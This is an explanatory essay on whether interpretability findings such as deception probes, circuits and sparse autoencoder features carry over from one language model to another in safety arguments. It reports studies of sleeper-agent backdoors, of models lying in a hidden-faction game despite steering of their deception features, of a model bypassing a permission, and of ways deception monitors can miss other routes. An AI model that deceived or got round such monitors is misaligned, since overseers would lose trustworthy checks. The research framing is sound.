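# Extrapolating from the internal structure of today's neural networks to the safety of future systems

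## What it takes to argue from one network to another

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that they do not need to understand the mechanisms a network learns, and in almost all cases do not. A structural finding is a claim about what some part or pattern inside a network does, such as "this pattern of activity tracks deception." "The model answered honestly in 94 of 100 tests" is not a structural finding, because it concerns only outputs.

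People who work on AI safety want structural findings because test results can mislead. A model that picks up the signs of a test may behave well only during the test, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason to examine internals. But each finding comes from a particular network, the source model, while the safety question usually concerns a different one, the target model, which may be newer, larger or closed to outsiders. Many of the best-known results come from toy or small networks. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), results from small models carry over to large, unexamined ones if different networks learn the same internal structures (the universality hypothesis). Otherwise, each network needs its own investigation.

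### What researchers find inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running sum called the residual stream:

activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

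Attention heads move information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

A feature is a property that the activations represent. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model given the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers look for features in directions rather than single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the feature is present. In a standard example, pushing the activations along one direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues add that finding such a direction does not show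 that the model represents refusal only there. They treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without anyone naming them in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times that size has 32,768 entries, and a typical setting allows 32 of them to be active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most and label the entry, for example "chemicals used in explosives".

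Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a task. The textbook example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. After "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs". One attention head adds a record of the previous token to each token's position, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came just before it. A second head, working at the final "D", attends to the position with that record and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

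A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 labelled prompts to train probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. On types of prompt they had not seen, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. AUROC here is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

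A probe establishes a correlation. The activations contain the information, but later layers may never use it. To find out whether they do, researchers intervene. One method, ablation, switches a component off. Ablating the heads of the repetition circuit in a small model impairs the model's ability to learn from its context. Another method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from a different input. If a model lies on one prompt and tells the truth on another, and copying some activations from the truthful run into the lying run makes the answer truthful, then those activations carry something that the answer depends on. A null result is harder to interpret. When an ablation changes nothing, the model may not have been using the component, or it may have another way to produce the same behaviour.

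### Five premises

Take an invented but ordinary case. A team trains a deception probe on a mid-sized open model, using labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, and the probe separates them well. Some months later the developer releases a successor, and a safety report on the successor cites the probe. (Work of this kind exists: Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters.) For the citation to support a conclusion about the successor, up to five things have to be true:

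1. The structure does the stated job in the source model.
2. The target model has a corresponding structure.
3. That structure does the same job in the target, in the conditions of use.
4. This stays true as the developer trains the target further and deploys it.
5. Nothing else in the target produces the hazard.

The argument can already fail in the source model. A "deception probe" may respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples, such as a nervous style or a certain topic. Tsatsos's harmful-request probes had a mild form of this problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were benign, so they were responding partly to the appearance of harm.

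The evidence needed from the source model depends on how the finding will be used. A detector needs only a reliable correlation. Researchers at Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Barez and colleagues report that these probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99, although nobody had shown that the probed direction caused the misbehaviour. Suppressing deception by editing out a direction also requires evidence that the direction causes the deception.

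Correspondence between networks is harder to define than it sounds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) starts from the question of what it would mean for circuits in two models to be the same. What would count as evidence of correspondence depends on the answer. In the case of the deception probe, a successor model might represent deception in the same layer and along the same direction, elsewhere in the network, or as several separate things that a single direction cannot capture.

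The words "in the conditions of use" matter because a detector can stop being useful even when the structure it was built on survives. Tsatsos set each probe's alarm threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection. With the same network and thresholds, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of the harmful prompts in another collection.

A separate problem is that developers keep training models after evaluating them, so the evaluation describes an earlier version, as Barez and colleagues point out. The mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same, so retesting the outputs would not reveal the change.

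The last premise, unlike the others, concerns everything in the target apart from the structure that anyone studied. The successor might deceive through a mechanism that does not involve the direction the probe reads. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to learn what each piece does and starting from a concept to look for the piece that matches it. A deception probe takes the second approach, so however well it works, it gives no information about mechanisms that its makers did not think to look for.

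Different safety claims require different items on the list. A warning that a hazard can occur requires the least. One network in which training has produced a hidden trigger is enough to show that training can produce hidden triggers. A warning about a particular successor also requires some reason to think that the successor could have a similar hazard, but a realistic possibility is enough when checking takes little effort.

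The claim that a detector works on the successor needs the first four premises, but not the fifth if it means only that the probe flags the sort of deception it was built to flag. Report writers easily slip from this to the stronger claim that the model is not deceiving anyone because the probe flagged nothing. That is an absence claim, and it needs all five premises. The first four make the lack of a flag informative about one route to deception, and the fifth rules out the other routes. An absence claim is often what a developer most wants to put into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

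A little arithmetic shows how fast the support thins out. Suppose the report's writers are 90% confident of each premise, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all five hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The detector claim has four premises, so the figure is 0.66. For an argument with five premises, being 90% sure of all of them together requires about 98% confidence in each. High confidence in some premises doesn't make up for low confidence in another. With 99% confidence in each of the first four and 50% in the fifth, the product is 0.48.

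The 0.59 limits what this argument contributes. It is not the probability that the successor is free of the hazard. If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows, but the conclusion may also be true when one of them fails, because the successor may be honest for reasons that have nothing to do with the probe. Written out:

P(no hazard) = 0.59 + 0.41 × P(no hazard, given that some premise fails)

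If that last probability is 0.8, perhaps because the successor did well in other tests, the total is 0.92. If it is 0.2, the total is 0.67. The total is therefore at least 0.59, and anything above that has to come from other evidence. The 90% figures are illustrative. In a real case they would differ from premise to premise, and people would dispute most of them.

### What gets carried over

"The probe carries over to the successor" can mean three things. It can mean that the probe's weights work on the new model unchanged (the artefact carries over). It can mean that a probe refitted on the new model, with the same recipe and the same kind of data, works there (the procedure carries over). Or it can mean that a general statement, such as "models of this sort represent deception along a direction that a linear probe can find", is also true of the new model (the regularity carries over).

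Tsatsos compared reusing a trained probe with training a new one. He trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been tuned for chat, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, or training the base model further on text written by a stronger model. On the prompt collection used for training, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. New probes trained on each successor scored only 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones.

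The probes still worked on the distilled models even though the representation had moved. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions about the shape of the two groups, a probe that loses accuracy only because of such a turn keeps a share of the separation between the groups equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. The probes kept 88% to 98%. A likely reason is that a probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights, so any part of the turn at right angles to them has no effect. Tsatsos presents this as an exploratory pattern, and his probes detect harmful requests, not deception. The result does show that the angle between two models' directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

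Refitting avoids the worry about moved directions but may require new labelled data. Prompts labelled for harmfulness can be reused for every model, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on the model that gave it. To refit for deception, the team would need fresh examples of the successor deceiving someone, and a well-behaved successor may produce few. Refitting also requires access to the successor's activations. Once the team has that access, it is no longer arguing about an unexamined model, and it relies on the source model only for confidence in the refitting method.

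Two networks can use a similar algorithm even when a list of the components that implement it in one is useless for the other. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which similar algorithms recurred across training checkpoints and model sizes, but different components carried them out. Someone who knew only which components mattered in one model would have looked in the wrong place in the next.

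### How far away the target is

A "successor" model may have started from the old model's weights, or the developer may have trained it from scratch on different data, and the version number does not show which. The networks a researcher might extrapolate to fall into five kinds, ordered roughly by distance from the network studied, and they differ in what the researcher has to work with.

| Target | What it shares with the source | What a researcher can carry over |
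|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint, including a fine-tuned or distilled descendant | Starting weights, size, internal coordinates | Artefact, procedure, regularity |
| The same design trained from another random seed | Size, architecture, data | Procedure, regularity |
| A larger model of the same family | Architecture, much of the training recipe | Procedure, regularity |
| A model of another family | Often only the general type of architecture | Procedure, regularity |
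| A more capable successor not yet built | Unknown | Regularity |

All the successors Tsatsos tested belong in the top row, and the sleeper-agent probes fit the same pattern. He recounts that the probes' directions worked across models with different hidden goals built on the same base model, but not across base models.

An artefact such as a probe cannot be relied on to transfer, even to a network that differs only in its random seed. Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in the residual stream ties a feature to a particular axis, because rotating the whole coordinate system leaves the computation unchanged. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore place the same feature along different directions. A probe from one run will still return a score on the other, since their activations have the same length, but the score may be meaningless. With a larger model the failure is easy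 to see, because a probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to an activation of 5,120 numbers.

A description of how a mechanism works can carry over between networks of different sizes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) started from a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on a toy task about who gives what to whom. The analysis led to accurate predictions about GPT-2 Medium on a different, harder task, and suggested an intervention that corrected some of the larger model's errors. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is a proof of concept.

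Researchers have to translate between model families before they can apply a finding from one to another. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception probes, notes that families differ in the size and coordinates of their activations, and converts the activations into a comparable form before training a probe. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* learns a mapping that predicts a target model's circuit from a source model's, without a full search in the target. Both methods require access to the second network.

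A system that does not exist yet has no activations to translate and no examples for refitting the deception probe, and its architecture may be new as well. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed and tested current methods mostly on one kind of network, the transformer that writes text one token at a time. If the safety report in the running example is about a model still in planning, the probe can supply only a regularity observed in the networks that people have examined so far.

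## Whether the finding holds in the model it came from

The first premise is that a structure does the stated job in the source model. This is often false, even though researchers can examine that model directly. The reason is clearest for circuits, because researchers have a numerical test for them.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

A language model given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" will usually continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. To find the circuit behind it, they treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million.

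For each prompt, researchers write an altered version without the clue. If Tom gives the drink rather than John, the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. They then use activation patching, which gives one edge at a time its value from the altered prompt. The drop in the model's preference for "Mary" is that edge's score. Testing a million edges one by one takes too long, so most methods estimate the scores from gradients. Researchers average the scores over hundreds of prompts and keep the highest-ranked edges, for example the top 5%.

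To check this circuit, they disrupt everything outside it and measure how much of the preference survives:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, and "nothing" means every edge is disrupted. Suppose the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything disrupted and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, which is a common target. Faithfulness can exceed 1, when the circuit produces a larger gap than the whole model, and can fall below 0.

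A circuit that scores 0.8 leaves a fifth of the preference unexplained, and averaging hides edges that matter for only a few prompts. The circuit also may not be the only one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites work in which several circuits with little overlap each supported the same task.

### One task, several circuits

Faithfulness also gives no indication of how many mechanisms a circuit contains. Rai, Geva and Yao took two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When the team searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of prompts, they got one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. All but 2% of its edges came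 from the two separate circuits. Anyone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could take it for one mechanism. (This does not happen every time. With a cruder way of scoring edges, two of nine task pairs did not show the effect.)

The same thing might happen unnoticed within what researchers regard as one task. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Each variant changed either the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax ("John was given" instead of "John gave") or the domain ("Person X" instead of "John"). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and scored it on 200 test prompts from a sibling variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the sibling's own circuit by more than chance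 variation in the test prompts would explain.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the one-way failures are large. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen's circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions, while its circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on them.

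Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs in the last column as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms, because when transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Replacing names with letters broke transfer in both directions in all three models, which is hard to attribute to a quirk of one network.

In the seven pairs where circuits failed to transfer, the borrowed circuits still scored between 0.39 and 0.96, so they were measurably worse but not useless. In the case closest to the noise threshold, the shortfall was 5.9 percentage points against a threshold of 5.3. That threshold allows for chance in the test prompts but not for the considerable effect of chance in the prompts used to find the circuit. Even when two circuits came from separate halves of the same variant's prompts, their overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either) was 0.58.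 The overlap was 0.30 to 0.48 in the seven pairs and would be about 0.03 for random sets of edges, so the variants share much of their machinery. The study undermines the step from showing that a circuit is faithful on one set of prompts to concluding that it is how the model does the task.

One remedy is to sort the prompts by which edges matter for each before looking for circuits. When Rai and colleagues tried this, it separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. On the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

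### Features that depend on the training run

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, even when the prompts stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They counted a feature as shared if it matched one in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, the two runs shared 30% of their features.

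Separate training runs can produce different features because an autoencoder scores well if it can rebuild each activation from a few dictionary entries, and many different dictionaries do this about equally well. Which one it learns depends on the starting point. The features that the runs don't share are not obviously meaningless. One run on a small model had an entry for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted well where the entry would fire. The nearest entry in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words.

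Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across them. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, and removing them did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly tracked surface details, such as fragments of words.

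The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. On this view, a claim about the region can be sound even when a claim about "feature 4,127" is not. GPT-2 is small, though, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger models and larger dictionaries gave less overlap, so the 75% is probably too high for current systems.

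The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%, while reconstruction quality was close to the reference's almost from the start. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, even when most of its features have no close match in the reference.

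Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs should end up with the same features as data grows, provided that the runs share an objective, their data represent the same population, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its entries. The seed results give reason to doubt that the last two conditions hold. The study did not vary the seed, so it does not show how closely two full-size runs would agree.

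Another check is to train an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who did this with transformers whose weights were still random and found features with plausible automatically generated descriptions. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a concept in training. Running the same pipeline on a random network shows how many plausible descriptions the method produces when the network has learned nothing.

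### A label is not a function

Researchers label features in bulk by having a language model write the descriptions. They can then test whether a description predicts where else the feature will fire. As with a probe, success shows only a correlation. Researchers need to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it to do what its label names.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled deception features on models that were plainly lying. They adapted a party game in which players secretly belong to rival factions. They gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds, made it the hidden leader of one faction, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

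The team then examined a Gemma model using features that Google had published with automatic labels. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team set more than 100 deception-related features to their minimum or maximum, but the model still lied about its faction. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics.

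This may be because the labels are wrong, or because lying depends on many features at once and no single one controls it. Or the model may represent a bluff in a party game as play, in which case features learned from texts about betrayal would not be expected to fire. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They were also small, with 2 to 30 trials per model and no confidence intervals, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

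In a second test, the same team gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. They ignored the feature labels and looked at the overall pattern of feature activity, which separated the responses that made the trade from those that refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that unlabelled activity carries useful information. But the features that best separated the two groups concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so a detector built on them might flag any trade, honest or not.

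If deception features stay inactive when the model they came from is lying, a safety report can't treat their inactivity in a successor as evidence that the successor is honest.

### Reading activations or reading the transcript

Labels might mislead and still be useful to a careful investigator. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Would this change your answer?*, using a system called CHIVE that collects odd behaviour from ordinary conversations, edits the prompts and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The familiar names had apparently caused the error.

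The team asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, whether each such edit would alter the behaviour, a question with a known answer. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved by at most 15. Sometimes the agent saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language or answered questions about them.

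None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result held for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, for agents built on OpenAI's and Google's models, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. Members of the team had helped build two of the tools, so they had no motive to make those two look bad.

The agent did use the tools' outputs. In the code example, one output described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the point or misled the agent, and these cancelled out such gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. For the natural-language tool, a judge found an explicit link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

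This is evidence against using activations to explain why a model did something, which is only one use of structural findings, and not against interpretability as a whole. The team did not test circuits, and they barred the agent from intervening on the activations because that would come close to running the experiment the agent was meant to predict. The behaviours were mostly simple, and a good reader can get far with the transcript alone. Some questions may have been impossible to answer without running the edit.

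The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit and an agent had to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves a concept in the activations that stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually some part of the prompt, so nothing stands out in this way. If they are right, a tool's success on models trained to hide something is weak evidence of how well it explains ordinary behaviour.

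Anthropic uses such tools in its published safety evaluations, usually on questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss examples such as the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are at most suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies of this kind do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

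### Findings that pass

A defender of structural findings can concede these failures but attribute them to claims that were too broad or that nobody had tested by intervention. Narrow claims do hold up. For example, the circuits for repeated sequences transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons across three models.

Features tied to a single word are a better-tested example. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants. Such a feature's meaning is easy to check, because the word is either in the text or not. The team selected these features in GPT-2 by when they fired, and two other kinds of evidence agreed with the selection. The features' directions lay closer to the matching word's own representation than other features' directions did, and automatic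 descriptions named the word for 64% of them, against 8% of other features.

The team then deleted single-word features in six models and measured the score that the model gave to the word. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested. This is less surprising because the team chose features for this experiment whose directions already resembled a word's representation. The effects were also often small. For ordinary nouns, only 13% of deletions moved the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% for numbers. Still, the experiment tested the claim, because the scores might not have fallen.

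Even this result depends on the autoencoder. With LlamaScope, one published family of autoencoders, the model recovered almost completely from a deletion, and the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues ruled out the most obvious technical difference as the cause and suspect the way the autoencoders were trained. The finding is therefore about a feature in a given model, as found by a given kind of autoencoder.

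A deception feature has none of these advantages. It is harder to tell whether a statement is deceptive than whether a word is present, and the answer depends on the situation. Researchers can still run the same tests on the source model before making any claim about a successor. They can reword the prompts, retrain the autoencoder from another seed, try the labelling method on a random network, intervene on the feature, and compare the tool's results with those of someone who reads only the transcript.

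Rewording is the easiest of these and the most informative, because it leaves the network unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on prompts with names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, while the circuit found on the letter prompts scored 0.83. The original claim, that this circuit is how the model identifies the indirect object, is therefore false of GPT-2 Small. A larger model might work that way, but a claim that fails on reworded prompts in the network it came from gives no reason to think so. A researcher could reasonably narrow the claim to sentences with two personal names and ask whether that holds in a larger model.

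## When two networks have the same mechanism, and how often they do

Even if the narrowed claim about sentences with two personal names passes every test in GPT-2 Small, extending it to a larger model requires the second premise, that this model has a corresponding structure. The usual reason to expect one is the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits.

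In 2020 Olah and colleagues, who studied image-recognition networks, considered how interpretability research would depend on whether the hypothesis was true. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models that matter greatly to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If it is partly true, some lessons would transfer, but researchers would have to learn others afresh for each model. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, quotes the passage in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Most of the evidence since then favours partial transfer, so it is more useful to ask which lessons transfer.

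### Five kinds of correspondence

A circuit study typically ends with a list of attention heads, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 7 in a second network with the same design and training data may do the job that head 1 does in the first. No two brains match cell for cell either, so neuroscientists compare cells by what they do, when they are active, what they connect to and which genes they express. Trott borrowed this idea and proposed five axes along which mechanisms in two networks might correspond. The right-hand column below applies them to the deception probe of the running example.

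| Axis | A claim about attention heads | The same claim about the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both networks have heads that do X | Some direction in the successor tracks deception |
| Positional | The heads sit about halfway through the layers in both | The direction appears in the middle layers of both |
| Developmental | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens of training in both | The direction appears at about the same point in training |
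| Relational | The heads come right after heads that do Y in both | The same kinds of later component read the direction |
| Configurational | The heads occupy the same region of weight space in both | The direction has the same weights in both |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes the match more convincing, and disagreement can be informative if it coincides with a known difference between the models, such as size.

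The kind of correspondence a safety claim needs depends on how the claim will be used. Functional correspondence is enough to warn that the successor could have the same hazard. It is also enough for refitting the probe, although knowing roughly which layers to search saves time. Reusing the old probe's weights requires position and configuration to match too, at least approximately, as they did between Tsatsos's base models and their chat versions. Suppressing deception by editing the direction requires relational correspondence, because the effect of the edit depends on which later components read the direction and what they do with it. Developmental correspondence helps a developer decide when in training to start checking. None of the five is enough for an absence claim, because each is a relation between structures that somebody has already found.

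### Same answers, different algorithms

Even functional correspondence depends on how exactly the function is described, because two networks can do the same job under a loose description but different jobs under a more exact one. The clearest examples come from tiny networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Researchers can work out the algorithm in such a network almost completely.

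In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in small transformers that had learned this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the 225-degree direction from the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies on the same line through the centre, on the other side. Each line therefore identifies one answer. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

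Both kinds of network got nearly every problem right, but they could be told apart by their confidence. A pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while a clock network's do not. Which algorithm a network learned depended on design details such as its width and how freely its attention could vary, and some networks ran more than one algorithm at once.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the test to other group operations, a mathematical class that includes modular addition and the reordering of objects. They concluded that the networks all used algorithms from one family, but that which ones a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily between networks. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, however, Stander and colleagues (2023) described a different algorithm for the same problem in networks that had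 learned to combine reorderings. Either the networks differed or the two teams had described similar networks differently. If researchers can disagree about this in networks small enough to analyse in full, a claim that two language models share a mechanism needs to specify the level of description.

For a safety claim, two mechanisms should be compared at the level of detail where a difference between them would matter to the claim. Suppose one model represents deception by tracking whether a statement is false, and another by tracking whether the speaker wants to mislead. Both could be described as representing deception, and both might score well on a test made of plain lies. However, a probe that relied on falsehood would miss a true but misleading answer.

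### Heads that look one token back

Trott tested his axes on language models with a deliberately easy case, attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The circuit for repeated sequences starts with one of these heads. He used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training and repeated the training from different random seeds. Nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, gave him 36 networks with similar designs and the same training data. For each head, he measured the average share of each token's attention that went to the previous token in ten English stories.

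The heads formed at nearly the same time in networks of all sizes. Attention to the previous token rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the amount of training accounted for 95% of the variation across the networks. The histories of two networks had an average correlation of 0.99 when the networks were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger networks, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

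These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, climb and level off will correlate strongly. "The same time" is also approximate, since the common curve puts the onset somewhere between 512 and 2,000 steps, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. Still, that is a narrow window, because the heads could have formed at any point in about 300 billion tokens of training.

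The layer in which the heads formed was much harder to predict. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they had only a weak tendency to form in the middle layers.

Trott measured where the heads attend but not how the rest of the network uses their output. The experiment therefore doesn't settle their function, the one axis he considers necessary. The 36 networks also learned from the same text, which may be why the timing agrees so well. The timing might differ among models trained on different data.

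Trott also asks which mechanisms are likely to recur at all. His best candidate is the induction head, the second head in the circuit for repeated sequences. Earlier researchers had found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, working together with a head that looks one token back. That is correspondence on four of the five axes. (How much these heads contribute to a model's general ability to learn from its prompt is still in dispute.)

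He gives two reasons for their success. Induction heads work on tokens rather than on a concept that researchers brought with them, and copying earlier sequences directly helps predict the next token, which is what training rewards. Deception, by contrast, is a human concept, and next-token training only indirectly rewards a model for representing it, for instance when a character in a story is lying. The mechanisms with the best evidence of universality are therefore unlike the ones safety researchers most want to find.

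### Whole circuits at different sizes

A single head is a small part of a mechanism. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits, again in Pythia. They used four tasks that even small models can learn:

- identifying the indirect object ("Mary" in the example with John and Mary)
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
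- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"
- choosing the pronoun that fits a name, as in "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"

Researchers searched each of several models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training.

Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of them. Heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as, or just before, the models began to identify indirect objects. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. Tigges and colleagues connect this to the idea that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, which would mean that models trained on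 the same text learn them at similar times.

The heads that performed a given task changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in layer 5 stopped finding the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday), and a head in layer 11 took over. The model's performance held steady through such changes.

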